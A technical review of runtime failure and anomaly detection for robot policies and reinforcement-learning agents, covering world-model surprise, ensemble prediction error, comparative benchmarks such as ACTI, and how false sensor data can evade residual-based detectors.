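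On the unfamiliar boxes, this check caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm on 93% of successes. But a robot can carry out a bad plan consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In tests with mostly this kind of failure, comparing plans caught only 44%. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, which raised the share caught to 93%. The model needs video for this. When GPT-4o received only a single image, it classified every box-closing run as a failure. With a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

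FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combines novelty with uncertainty about actions. To measure novelty, it passes the policy's image features through a fixed network with random weights. A second network learns to reproduce the fixed network's outputs on successful runs, and its error tends to grow when the features are unfamiliar.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible actions and estimates their entropy, which is low when the actions form a few tight groups and high when they scatter. Variance would be misleading because if half the samples go left around an obstacle and half go right, the variance is high even though both choices are good. FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high.

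Across five tasks, FIPER, which raises an alarm only when both scores call for one, caught 92% of failures and raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, it caught nearly every failure but raised false alarms on 95% of successful runs. Requiring both is a large improvement, although a false alarm rate of 35% would still be a nuisance. The researchers chose each method's settings using results from these same tasks, so the figures are probably optimistic. FIPER could miss a frozen camera, because the image would be familiar and the policy's uncertainty about what to do might be low.

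Mahato and Ren trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of the policy, OpenVLA, to recognise the steps just before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.972 on failed runs with the black rectangle, but fell to 0.689 when they shifted the camera image instead. The training and test runs had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised familiar runs.

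With a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images, the probe still gave an average of 3.3 warnings per run on those images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy often fails even when the images are unaltered.

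## Using a learned world model's prediction error

Some faults, such as a delayed camera feed, leave every observation looking familiar. To catch them, an agent has to compare each observation with what its last action should have caused. A learned world model makes this possible without hand-written equations. Engineers record readings and actions while everything works, and a neural network learns to predict the next reading from earlier readings and actions. Its prediction errors can then serve as residuals, like those of a parity check or a Kalman filter.

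Equations provide three things that a network lacks. Parity relations show which faults cancel out and can never be detected, but a network does not. A position residual of −3 m has only a few possible causes, whereas an error spread over hundreds of learned features is hard to interpret. Engineers can calculate the cart's normal residual of 0.71 m from its sensor noise, but they have to measure a network's normal errors, which vary from one situation to another. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar gap between control theory, which can offer strong safety guarantees for fairly simple systems with known dynamics, and most learned agents, which have none.

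### Surprise

DreamerV2 is an agent that learns to act by practising inside its own world model. The model is recurrent, which means that it carries a summary of the past from step to step. At each step it does the following:

1. **Update the history.** A network computes a new summary h from the previous summary, the previous state and the last action.
2. **Predict.** From h alone, the model computes a probability distribution over the current state z, written p(z | h). This is the prior.
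3. **Observe.** The model combines h with the new image x to compute a second distribution, q(z | h, x). This is the posterior.

The state z is a short code that the network learns, so its numbers don't have to correspond to positions or speeds. Training rewards the model for reconstructing the image from h and z, and for making the prior close to the posterior.

These steps resemble a Kalman filter's prediction and correction. Surprise measures how far the new image moves the belief, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

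surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

This is the average of log(q/p) when z follows q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and otherwise positive. If both are normal distributions over a single number, with means μ_q and μ_p and standard deviations σ_q and σ_p, then

KL = ln(σ_p / σ_q) + [σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)²] / (2σ_p²) − ½

Suppose the cart's model predicts a position of 110 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the camera image reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 m:

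| Prior | Posterior | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m ± 1 m | 110 m ± 0.5 m | 0.32 |
| 110 m ± 1 m | 107 m ± 0.5 m | 4.82 |
| 110 m ± 3 m | 107 m ± 0.5 m | 1.81 |

Surprise is above zero even when the prediction is exactly right, because the image makes the belief more precise. A 3 m correction is less surprising when the prediction is vague.

For a Kalman filter that tracks one number, the part of the surprise that depends on the reading is K/2 times the chi-squared statistic, where K is the gain. DreamerV2's codes are discrete, so this formula does not apply to them, but surprise means the same thing.

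### A threshold from the model itself

Surprise still needs a threshold. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, obtain one by running the same model again with an empty history, h₀. Their detector raises an alarm when

KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] > KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ q(z | h₀, x)]

Every term measures a distance from the full belief, which uses both the history and the image. The left side is the ordinary surprise, which is the error of a prediction made from the history alone. The right side is how much closer the image alone comes to the full belief than a prediction that uses neither. In normal operation, the left side is small because the history predicts well, and the right side is large because the image is informative.

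A change can break this inequality in two ways. If the prediction from the history is wrong, the left side grows. If the image is unfamiliar, the model may interpret it differently with and without the history, which shrinks the right side. The right side can even become negative, which always triggers the alarm because the surprise on the left side is never negative.

Suppose the cart is on a 1 km track. Without history or an image, the model places it at 500 m ± 300 m. The image alone gives 110 m ± 0.6 m, and the full belief is 110 m ± 0.5 m. The right side is 6.7, far above the normal surprise of 0.32. The alarm sounds once the image moves the belief by more than about 3.6 m. On a similar track ten times as long, that limit would be about 4.3 m. So the method does have a threshold, but the model sets it, and engineers can't choose the false alarm rate.

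Probability theory doesn't guarantee the inequality either. Zollicoffer and colleagues justify it by assuming an accurate, well-trained model whose surprise is close to zero. Even with such a model, a cart that tracked only its position and observed only its wheel speed would raise an alarm at every step, because without a history, speed gives no information about position and the right side would be zero.

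Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on DreamerV2 in a grid world with keys and doors, four Atari games, and four simulated bodies viewed through a camera. They trained each agent in the normal environment, then changed something and recorded 300 episodes without retraining. These results show the range:

| Change | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari): cars become invisible | At least 0.99 | Under 0.01 steps |
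| Balancing pole: heavy noise | At least 0.99 | 3 steps |
| Boxing (Atari): "one arm" variant | 0.71 | 53 steps |
| Walking robot: light noise | 0.57 | 18 steps |
| Four-legged robot: altered damping | 0.51 | 90 to 113 steps |

The new method's false alarm rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment. An earlier detector from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the simulated bodies, even after tuning. But the earlier detector was often faster. With light noise on the balancing pole, it took about 4 steps, compared with 24 for the new method.

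Detection was no better than chance for damping. It also depended on the type of model. A transformer-based world model had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.88 on the three Freeway changes, compared with at least 0.98 for DreamerV2.

Some alarms come from gaps in the agent's experience. In the grid world, an agent that always walked from left to right never saw the back of a door. When it later started on the right, the method flagged the door as new, although the door had not changed. In a test with a disabled goal, detection accuracy was 49%, and it rose to 91% when the agent had trained from both sides.

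### The closest of many predictions

A model can also predict readings directly. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a detector known as PEDM, which uses an ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately for the same task. Mittag and colleagues describe their version of it:

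1. Each network takes the current state and action and computes a normal distribution over the next state.
2. The detector draws several possible next states from each distribution.
3. The score is the distance from the observed next state to the nearest of these samples.
4. The threshold is the highest score on normal data that the networks did not train on.

Danesh and Fern's detector uses the average distance to the samples instead. Suppose the cart drives over gravel, where its movement varies a lot, and then over smooth concrete, where it hardly varies. On both surfaces it reports a position of 111.3 m:

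| Surface | Sampled predictions (m) | Average distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 108.6, 109.5, 110.3, 111.4 | 1.4 m | 0.1 m |
| Concrete | 109.9, 110.0, 110.1, 110.1 | 1.3 m | 1.2 m |

The reading is ordinary on gravel and very unusual on concrete. The average ranks the two cases in the wrong order, while the minimum separates them clearly. But the minimum can miss a faulty reading when a network predicts a very wide range, because some sample will lie close to almost any reading.

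Ensemble disagreement measures how much the networks' predictions differ from each other. Unlike prediction error, it doesn't use the observed next state. If the cart's satellite receiver fails on a familiar stretch of track, five networks might all predict positions between 110.0 and 110.1 m, so their disagreement would be tiny even if the receiver reports 90 m. The disagreement may grow a step later, once the false reading becomes an input.

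Networks in an ensemble disagree mainly where they had little training data, so their disagreement shows where predictions are unreliable. An agent can compute this disagreement before acting, which makes it useful for planning. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) uses an autoencoder instead, and its planner penalises actions whose predicted results look unfamiliar to the autoencoder. In a simulated cloth-handling task, this reduced the average distance from the target shape by about 40%.

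### Calibrated transitions

Prashant and colleagues, whose detection guarantee is disputed in an earlier section, use five conditional autoencoders. Each reconstructs the observed next state using the previous state. The reconstruction error should be large for transitions that were rare in training, but an autoencoder may also reconstruct a faulty state well.

The detector raises an alarm only if all five errors exceed a threshold taken from normal data. To guarantee 95% detection, the published algorithm sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of normal errors. A single autoencoder with this threshold would catch at least 95% of faults if faulty steps scored at least as high as normal ones, but it would also flag about 95% of normal steps. Requiring all five autoencoders to agree would reduce the false alarm rate to 77% if their errors were independent, and would reduce it less if the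 errors tended to rise together. It would also reduce the detection rate. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate.

In four simulated tasks with altered physics or disturbed actions, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, somewhat higher than PEDM's in each. None of the tests altered the sensor readings, so they don't show how well the method detects a broken sensor.

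### Monitors on real robots

Three studies published in 2026 applied world models to robots. In Ward and colleagues' study, a technician more than 7,000 miles away steered a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables. A pretrained network compresses the images from the gripper cameras. A small world model, trained only on normal runs, predicts the next compressed images and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

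The world model's prediction error classified 87.9% of test runs correctly, and its predicted uncertainty classified 92.0%. The paper's proposed explanation is that a prediction can match by chance even in an abnormal situation, whereas high uncertainty is harder to produce by accident. But the test set had only seven normal runs and nine failures, so the difference amounts to less than one run. In one failure, uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable. It also rose during harmless attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in the training data.

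Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, trained two models to detect and partly diagnose failures when a camera reads industrial gauges. One learned from 14 videos of good views, the other from 14 videos of known failures, such as a hidden needle. A new video counts as a success if only the first model predicts it well, and as a known failure if only the second does. If neither does, the video counts as an anomaly, such as one with glare or blur.

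With thresholds at the 90th percentile, the error in the compressed images correctly classified about 91% of anomalies and about 91% of successes. At the 95th percentile, accuracy fell to 77% for anomalies and 76% for successes. Comparing full images at the 90th percentile correctly classified fewer than half of each, because the pretrained network reconstructed failures well too. The alarms came on average about 2 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer noticed the problem. But on the physical robot, each classification took about three minutes, mostly because of the network connection to the computer running the models.

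*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the three tests, which covered 320 failed and 80 successful runs on four surgical tasks. Two tasks were simulated, and two used a real da Vinci robot with synthetic tissue. The 20 kinds of failure included dropped needles, blood on the lens, distorted movements and a frozen camera.

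The model takes four past images and the next four commands, and uses flow matching to learn the range of images that normally follows. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise gradually into plausible outcomes. The detector runs this process backwards, from the observed image to the noise that would have produced it. Abnormal outcomes lead back to more extreme noise values than ordinary ones, so the score is the squared distance of that noise from zero. For each task, the alarm threshold is the highest score in 19 successful runs.

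With the camera on the robot's wrist, the scores compared as follows:

| Score | Failures caught | False alarms | Frozen camera caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards flow, with commands | 95.6% | 2.5% | 9 of 10 |
| Backwards flow, without commands | 83.4% | 3.8% | 2 of 10 |
| Familiarity of each observation | 61.9% | 2.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Prediction error of the same model | 19.7% | 7.5% | 2 of 10 |
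| Uncertainty of the same model | 4.1% | 0% | 0 of 10 |

The frozen camera shows most clearly why an agent should consider its actions when checking its perception. A still scene can be normal, but not while the robot's commands should be moving the instrument. Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check may be enough for such a simple fault. A distorted response to commands is harder to check for directly. In the needle task, the full method caught all 20 cases of distorted response, compared with 11 when it didn't use the commands.

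On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. Across four trainings of the model, the method caught an average of 93.4% of failures, with 4.7% false alarms. Results varied only moderately between trainings but depended heavily on the camera's position. With a fixed camera farther from the instrument, the method caught only 46.2% of failures.

Uncertainty was the better score in Ward and colleagues' study but almost useless in Huang and colleagues' surgical study. Huang and colleagues calculated it from 16 sampled predictions, whereas Ward's network outputs it directly. The tasks also differed, so the two studies don't establish which score is better in general. But the surgical result shows that a good world model can be a poor detector if engineers choose the wrong score.

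Some newer monitors use the internal features a predictive model has learned. *FARM* (2026) leaves a robot's pretrained world model unchanged and trains a small network to recognise failures from its internal state. *RoboMonitor* (2026) learns features by prediction, and in 40 trials of a real packing task it caught 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery by mistake.

### Randomness mistaken for novelty

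Soft tissue deforms a little differently each time, so any single prediction will often be wrong even when nothing has failed. Huang and colleagues suggest this is a reason plain prediction error performs poorly. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) reduces the problem by dividing each error by the standard deviation that the model predicts. This can also hide real faults, because if the model predicts a standard deviation of 5 m, a 3 m error counts as only 0.6.

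Prediction error can also mislead when the predicted distribution has the wrong shape. Suppose that on patchy ice the cart ends half its steps at 108 m and half at 110 m. A network that can output only one normal distribution will centre it on 109 m, where the cart never ends up. A false reading of 109 m will then have the smallest possible error.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that prediction errors typically rise late in a run, particularly near contact with objects. This rise may trigger a detector's alarm even if a fault has had no effect.

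### A posterior that ignores the observation

Surprise measures how much an image changes the model's belief, not how much the image differs from the model's prediction. If training produces a model whose posterior ignores the image, a failure called posterior collapse, the posterior always equals the prior and surprise is always zero. A detector based on surprise would then raise no alarm even if the agent lost all visual input.

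A milder version affects any model that gives a noisy sensor little weight. In the cart's Kalman filter, the gain is 0.18, so a 3 m innovation moves the belief by only 0.54 m. The innovation is 5.4 times its normal standard deviation, which gives a chi-squared statistic of about 29. But it adds only 2.7 to the surprise, and would add even less with a lower gain.

The detection bound partly guards against this. If an image without a history has no effect on the model's posterior, the right side is zero and any surprise triggers the alarm. But if the image has no effect with a history either, both sides are zero and the alarm does not trigger. Engineers can test for this failure by replacing the image with an unrelated one and checking that the posterior changes. They can also monitor the ordinary residual alongside surprise.

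### A model that generalises to the fault

A model trained on many surfaces may infer from a few seconds of sliding that the cart is on ice, and then predict the rest of the slide accurately. This helps with control, but the prediction error returns to normal while the cart is still on the ice, so an alarm that requires the error to stay high may never go off. Similarly, if the training recordings include data from a faulty sensor that nobody noticed, the model learns the fault as normal behaviour.

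One remedy is to monitor what the model infers as well as its prediction errors. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* estimates hidden features of the robot's dynamics and computes a second score from how unusual the estimate is. If the cart's estimated grip fell far below its normal range, this score could reveal the ice even if every prediction were accurate. The method works only if the estimated features capture the change.

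### A history contaminated by bad readings

A learned model predicts from past observations, so faulty readings soon become inputs to its later predictions. As with the cart's parity relation, a sudden jump in the receiver's reported position may raise the error for only one step. After that, the model may correctly predict each false position from the previous one.

Huang and colleagues suspect that this contributed to some of the fixed camera's failures. When objects started in unusual places, the history was abnormal from the beginning, and their method caught only 3 of 20 cases. A score for the unfamiliarity of each observation caught 19. Raising an alarm when either score was too high increased the fixed camera's overall detection rate from 46.2% to 64.1%, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

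The agent can also predict several steps ahead from the last trusted observation, as in the cart's uncorrected prediction. Later bad readings can't affect this prediction, but its errors accumulate, as Jing and Boularias note. The agent can rely on the prediction only while its normal error is smaller than the fault the agent needs to detect.

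## What comparative tests of detectors show

Most of the scores so far come from separate studies that tested detectors on different faults, so they can't show which kind of detector works best. A comparative test runs several detectors on the same faults. Researchers have done this mainly in simulation, where they can start a fault at a known step and repeat the run many times.

### The first shared tests

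Danesh and Fern published one of the first comparative tests in 2021, using seven simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking. Each test run started normally, and one of eight faults began at a random step. Four faults affected the sensor channel: noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and slow drift. The other four altered the dynamics through wind from either side, different gravity, or changes to the agent's body or engines. They avoided faults that made the agent crash almost immediately, because a crash is trivial to detect.

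Averaged over four prediction methods, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for detecting sensor faults, depending on the task, but only 0.77 to 0.83 for detecting changed dynamics. The changed dynamics also did more harm. In the spacecraft task, they cut the average reward from 214 to between 81 and 118, while sensor faults cut it to between 124 and 186.

The detectors raised an alarm about five to seven steps after the fault on average, but they also raised alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps. A detector that raised alarms at random on 10% of steps would flag every fault after about ten steps on average, so these delays are less impressive than they look. Danesh and Fern wanted false alarm rates to fall by orders of magnitude.

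### Two statistics against 794

In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues designed tests to imitate persistent faults, with random noise throughout the run. When the fault begins, the noise stays the same size, but its value at each step starts to depend on its value one or two steps earlier. They tested this in both the agent's observations (a sensory anomaly) and the state itself (a semantic anomaly).

PEDM, which compares each observation with the closest of many predictions, had an average AUROC of only 0.59 on the sensory tests and 0.57 on the semantic ones. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, calculates 794 statistics, including peaks, correlations and frequencies, from the last ten readings of each sensor. An algorithm called an isolation forest then scores how easily random splits of the data separate these statistics from normal ones. DEXTER had the best AUROC in 28 of these 30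 tests.

The ranking reversed on severe, abrupt faults. When strong random disturbances affected the pole-balancing agent's actions, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 and raised an alarm after 1.7 steps on average. DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.55 and took 69 steps, because it needs a window of readings. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other measures how similar the newest reading is to the nine before it, and is proportional to exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of the squared differences and σ is a setting. Averaged over 24 tests with correlated noise, AUROC was 0.60 for PEDM, 0.75 for DEXTER and 0.82 for DEEDEE. The mean alone reached 0.76. Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. On 20 tests with other faults,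 such as a heavier body or a constant push, DEEDEE averaged 0.76 and DEXTER 0.79.

Aljaafari and colleagues could not explain why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither statistic measures correlation directly. The reason may be that both statistics change a great deal when the correlation begins. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If it is independent from step to step, most of it cancels in the mean of ten readings, which has a standard deviation of 0.32. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, much less cancels, and the standard deviation of the mean is 0.92. The average value of d also falls, from 18 to about 4, because the newest reading is now close to the others.

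DEEDEE's success suggests that these faults are too easy to detect to show whether a more complex detector is worth using. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) reports the same problem in another field, where one line of code could reproduce much of what a neural network achieved on a popular Yahoo data set. Aljaafari and colleagues call for harder tests, including faults designed to deceive the detector.

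### Nine faults on one spacecraft

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, covers a wider range of faults. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of the simulated spacecraft, then tested them on 20 runs with each of nine faults. Below, "window statistics" means a detector that summarises recent readings, as DEXTER does, and "density" means one that estimates how common a reading was in normal runs.

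| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Sudden shift in the level and spread of readings | Density | 0.997 |
| Each movement 2.2 times as large | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Engine stuck on one action | Density | 0.919 |
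| Movements that gradually become larger | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Readings up to ten steps late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

Corrupted readings are easy to detect because they look unlike anything in normal flight. Delayed readings look normal, so they can be detected only by comparing them with the agent's actions. Changed dynamics are easy to detect only when the change is large. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when movements were 120% larger than normal, but 0.608 when they were 15% larger.

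The density detector found the stuck engine because the spacecraft soon ended up in unusual positions. Mittag and colleagues point out that the detector picks up the fault's consequences but doesn't identify the engine as the cause.

PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 out of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score on separate normal data, and many faulty steps scored higher than normal ones but still below that threshold. The window statistics detector had an average AUROC of 0.839 and took an average of 49 steps. When movements became 2.2 times as large, it took 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM, and its AUROC was only slightly lower than PEDM's.

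Another limitation is that Mittag and colleagues added the faulty readings to recordings of finished flights, so the agent never reacted to them. In Danesh and Fern's tests, the agent received the false readings and acted on them, as it would in practice.

### Comparing the same moment in two runs

A detector's scores can rise during a normal run, for example as a spacecraft approaches the ground. If faults always start partway through a run, the faulty steps are also the late ones, and a detector can do well on the test just by distinguishing late steps from early ones.

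Suppose a detector's score rises by 1 at every step of a normal six-step run, and a fault begins at step 4:

| Run | Steps 1–3 | Steps 4–6 | AUROC against steps 1–3 | AUROC against the normal run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | – | – |
| Fault with no effect | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fault that adds 1.5 to the score | 1, 2, 3 | 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 | 1 | 0.89 |

Comparing late steps with early ones gives a perfect result in both cases, even though one fault had no effect. Mittag and colleagues use matched-time evaluation, which compares each faulty run with a normal run at the same steps and with the same random seed, so that the normal rise affects both runs equally.

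The correction was largest for the Lyapunov divergence detector, which measures how quickly similar flight paths move apart. Its average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than chance. Even in flights with no fault, its scores separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81. PEDM's average fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), a survey, describes a similar problem, run-to-failure bias, in data sets where the anomalies come last. It adds that some of this bias may be unavoidable, since systems usually work before they fail. Matched-time evaluation avoids the bias but requires repeating a run exactly, which researchers can do only in simulation.

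### The ACTI study

The same team later published a larger comparison, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. It covers fifteen detectors and six tasks: the spacecraft, a swinging two-part arm, three simulated walking or running bodies, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The researchers trained ten agents for each task and set the strength of each fault before running any detector, so that their choice could not favour one detector over another.

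Their own detector, ACTI, learns two models. The forward model q_f gives the probability of the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. The reverse model q_r gives the probability of the earlier state from the later one and the action. At each step ACTI computes

i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

The researchers reasoned that a movement that is hard to predict forwards may be equally hard to predict backwards, so subtracting one prediction error from the other should cancel the difficulty and leave evidence of a fault. ACTI then measures how far i is from its normal value at that point in the run and averages that distance over the last 20 steps.

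The main results cover four faults: noise, readings set to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator. The false alarm rates below are measured at thresholds where the detector catches 95% of faulty steps. The delays are measured at a different threshold, which about 5% of normal steps exceed.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate | Delay (steps) | Time per step (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
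| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Prediction error of one model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |

ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. ACTI's speed would matter on a small processor or for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a second. PEDM is also fast enough for an agent that acts ten times a second, which has 100,000 microseconds per step.

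ACTI's reverse model had no demonstrated benefit. ACTI-Forward, a version with only the forward model, raised alarms about two steps sooner than the full version. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers recommend this simpler version and acknowledge that without it as a control, they would have credited ACTI's success to the wrong idea.

Averaging over 20 steps helped much more. At medium fault strength, it raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added four steps to the delay. This gain of 0.040 is almost the same as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM. PEDM scores each step separately, so adding the same averaging might close much of the gap. Comparing each score with normal scores from the same point in the run raised AUROC by 0.009 and cut the delay by 16 steps. This works for tasks with a regular timetable, such as landing, but would help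 less on a delivery robot whose journeys all differ.

In an early trial that compared late steps with early ones for a single agent, giving the detector the agent's actions as input appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09. With matched-time evaluation and ten agents per task, the gain was 0.010. One likely reason for the small gain is that a trained agent nearly always takes the same action in a given state, so the action can already be inferred from the state.

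But the four main faults did not include delays, for which actions should matter most. Delays were left out because their strength could not be controlled reliably in four of the six tasks. When the spacecraft's readings arrived late, ACTI had an AUROC of about 0.68 with actions and 0.52 without them, so the small average gain is a poor reason to leave actions out. Without delays, the 0.958 is an average over faults that are mostly easy to detect.

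### Fault types and detector families

The ACTI study reports some of the harder faults separately. The table shows matched-time AUROCs, averaged over several fault strengths:

| Fault | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder | Window statistics | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four main faults, six tasks | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Shuffled readings, spacecraft | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
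| Larger movements, spacecraft | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gradually larger movements, spacecraft | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Late readings, spacecraft | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Late readings, Breakout | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Smaller movements after one action, Breakout | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The first two detectors judge each reading by itself and perform close to chance whenever individual readings remain plausible. Predicting transitions helps, but no detector in the study exceeded 0.74 on late readings in either task.

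CUSUM did badly in both of the team's comparisons, with average AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.74. In the ACTI study, CUSUM added up how far the raw readings were from their normal average, but a spacecraft's altitude and speed move far from their averages on every normal flight. This result doesn't count against running CUSUM on a model's residuals, as control engineers do.

### Conditions outside these tests

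All of these comparisons took place in simulation, partly because real tests are slow. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), which tests failure detectors on robot arms, used 2,000 runs for simulated tasks but only 50 for tasks on real hardware. If half of those 50 runs failed and a detector caught 90% of the failures, the standard error of that 90% would be 6 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences above. The study also left one method out of its hardware results because that method ran too slowly.

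Results from robots that handle objects are less encouraging. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, which includes tests on a real robot, Mahalanobis distance distinguished failed runs from successful ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.61 to 0.78. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the failures classified correctly and the successes classified correctly, and chance is 0.5. These tests measured whether the robot completed its task, so they don't show how well the method detects a broken sensor.

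In both of Mittag and colleagues' comparisons, every fault began one third of the way through the run. The detectors didn't use this timing, but the tests never included a sensor that was already wrong at the start, as on Lion Air flight 610, or one that failed just before landing. Each run also had only one fault, and nobody adjusted the false readings to keep a detector's score low.

In these tests the agents carried on as before after an alarm, so the results don't show whether any alarm came early enough to prevent harm. The ACTI study's delay of 11 steps depends on a threshold that 5% of normal steps exceed. At ten checks a second, that would mean about 1,800 false alarms an hour, so a real system would need a much higher threshold and therefore a longer delay. The acceptable delay depends on how quickly the fault becomes dangerous and what the agent can do after an alarm.

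## Detecting deliberate deception of the sensors

An attacker can choose false sensor readings that keep the detector's score low, whereas a worn gyro or a frozen camera fails in the same way regardless of which detector is used. None of the comparative tests in the previous section included such an attacker, so they don't show how well any of those detectors would resist spoofing.

Security researchers usually assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the agent's model, its statistical test and its alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold doesn't catch this attacker, who switches to a milder attack that stays below the new threshold. The detection rate is then zero by definition, and AUROC can't help compare detectors. Engineers can still measure how much harm an attacker can do without triggering the alarm.

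### False data that leaves no residual

The simplest limit concerns readings taken at one instant. Suppose that y = Hx + e, where x is the state, H describes how the sensors measure it, and e is noise. The least-squares estimate of the state and its residual are

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy

r = y − Hx̂

Now an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state:

new estimate = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(y + Hc) = x̂ + c

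new residual = y + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = r

The attack shifts the estimate by c but leaves the residual unchanged, so no test of the residual can detect it. *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid* (Sun, Esnaola and colleagues, 2018) describes this limit for power grids, whose operators estimate the grid's state from many meters.

For example, suppose the cart has two satellite receivers, which read 100.2 m and 99.8 m. The estimate is 100 m and the residuals are ±0.2 m. If false signals add 5 m to both readings, the estimate becomes 105 m and the residuals are still ±0.2 m. If they add 5 m to only the first reading, the residuals grow to ±2.7 m.

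A random fault rarely has the form Hc, because it would have to disturb several sensors in exactly the right proportions. An attacker can arrange this, but only by controlling every reading that a real change of c would affect. If the cart also measures its distance from a wall, and that reading doesn't change while both receivers' readings shift by 5 m, the residual reveals the attack.

Some groups of drones check for spoofing by measuring the distances between them by radio and comparing these with the distances between the positions they get from satellite navigation. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, point out that false signals can evade this check by shifting every reported position by the same amount, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. In their simulation, a detector of this kind flagged such an attack only 1.7% of the time, less than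 its 5% false alarm rate.

### Hiding in the noise

An agent can check a sensor's readings against each other over time, but noise can hide false readings. *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor* (Bai and Gupta, 2014) studies a single state that follows x(k+1) = a x(k) + noise, measured by one noisy sensor that the attacker controls completely. A Kalman filter estimates the state, and a detector examines the filter's innovations, which are the differences between the received and predicted readings. If the false readings produce innovations with the same distribution as normal ones, no detector can tell the difference.

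In one example, an attacker reverses the sign of every reading. The filter is linear, so its estimates and innovations change sign too, and noise with its sign reversed looks like ordinary noise. But the estimate is now a mirror image of the correct one. If the state is multiplied by a = 0.9 at each step and both noise variances are 1, the average squared error rises from 1.5 to 16.6. An agent that ignored the sensor and always guessed zero would have an error of only 5.3. If |a| is 1 or more, the state doesn't tend to return to zero, and the error can grow without limit.

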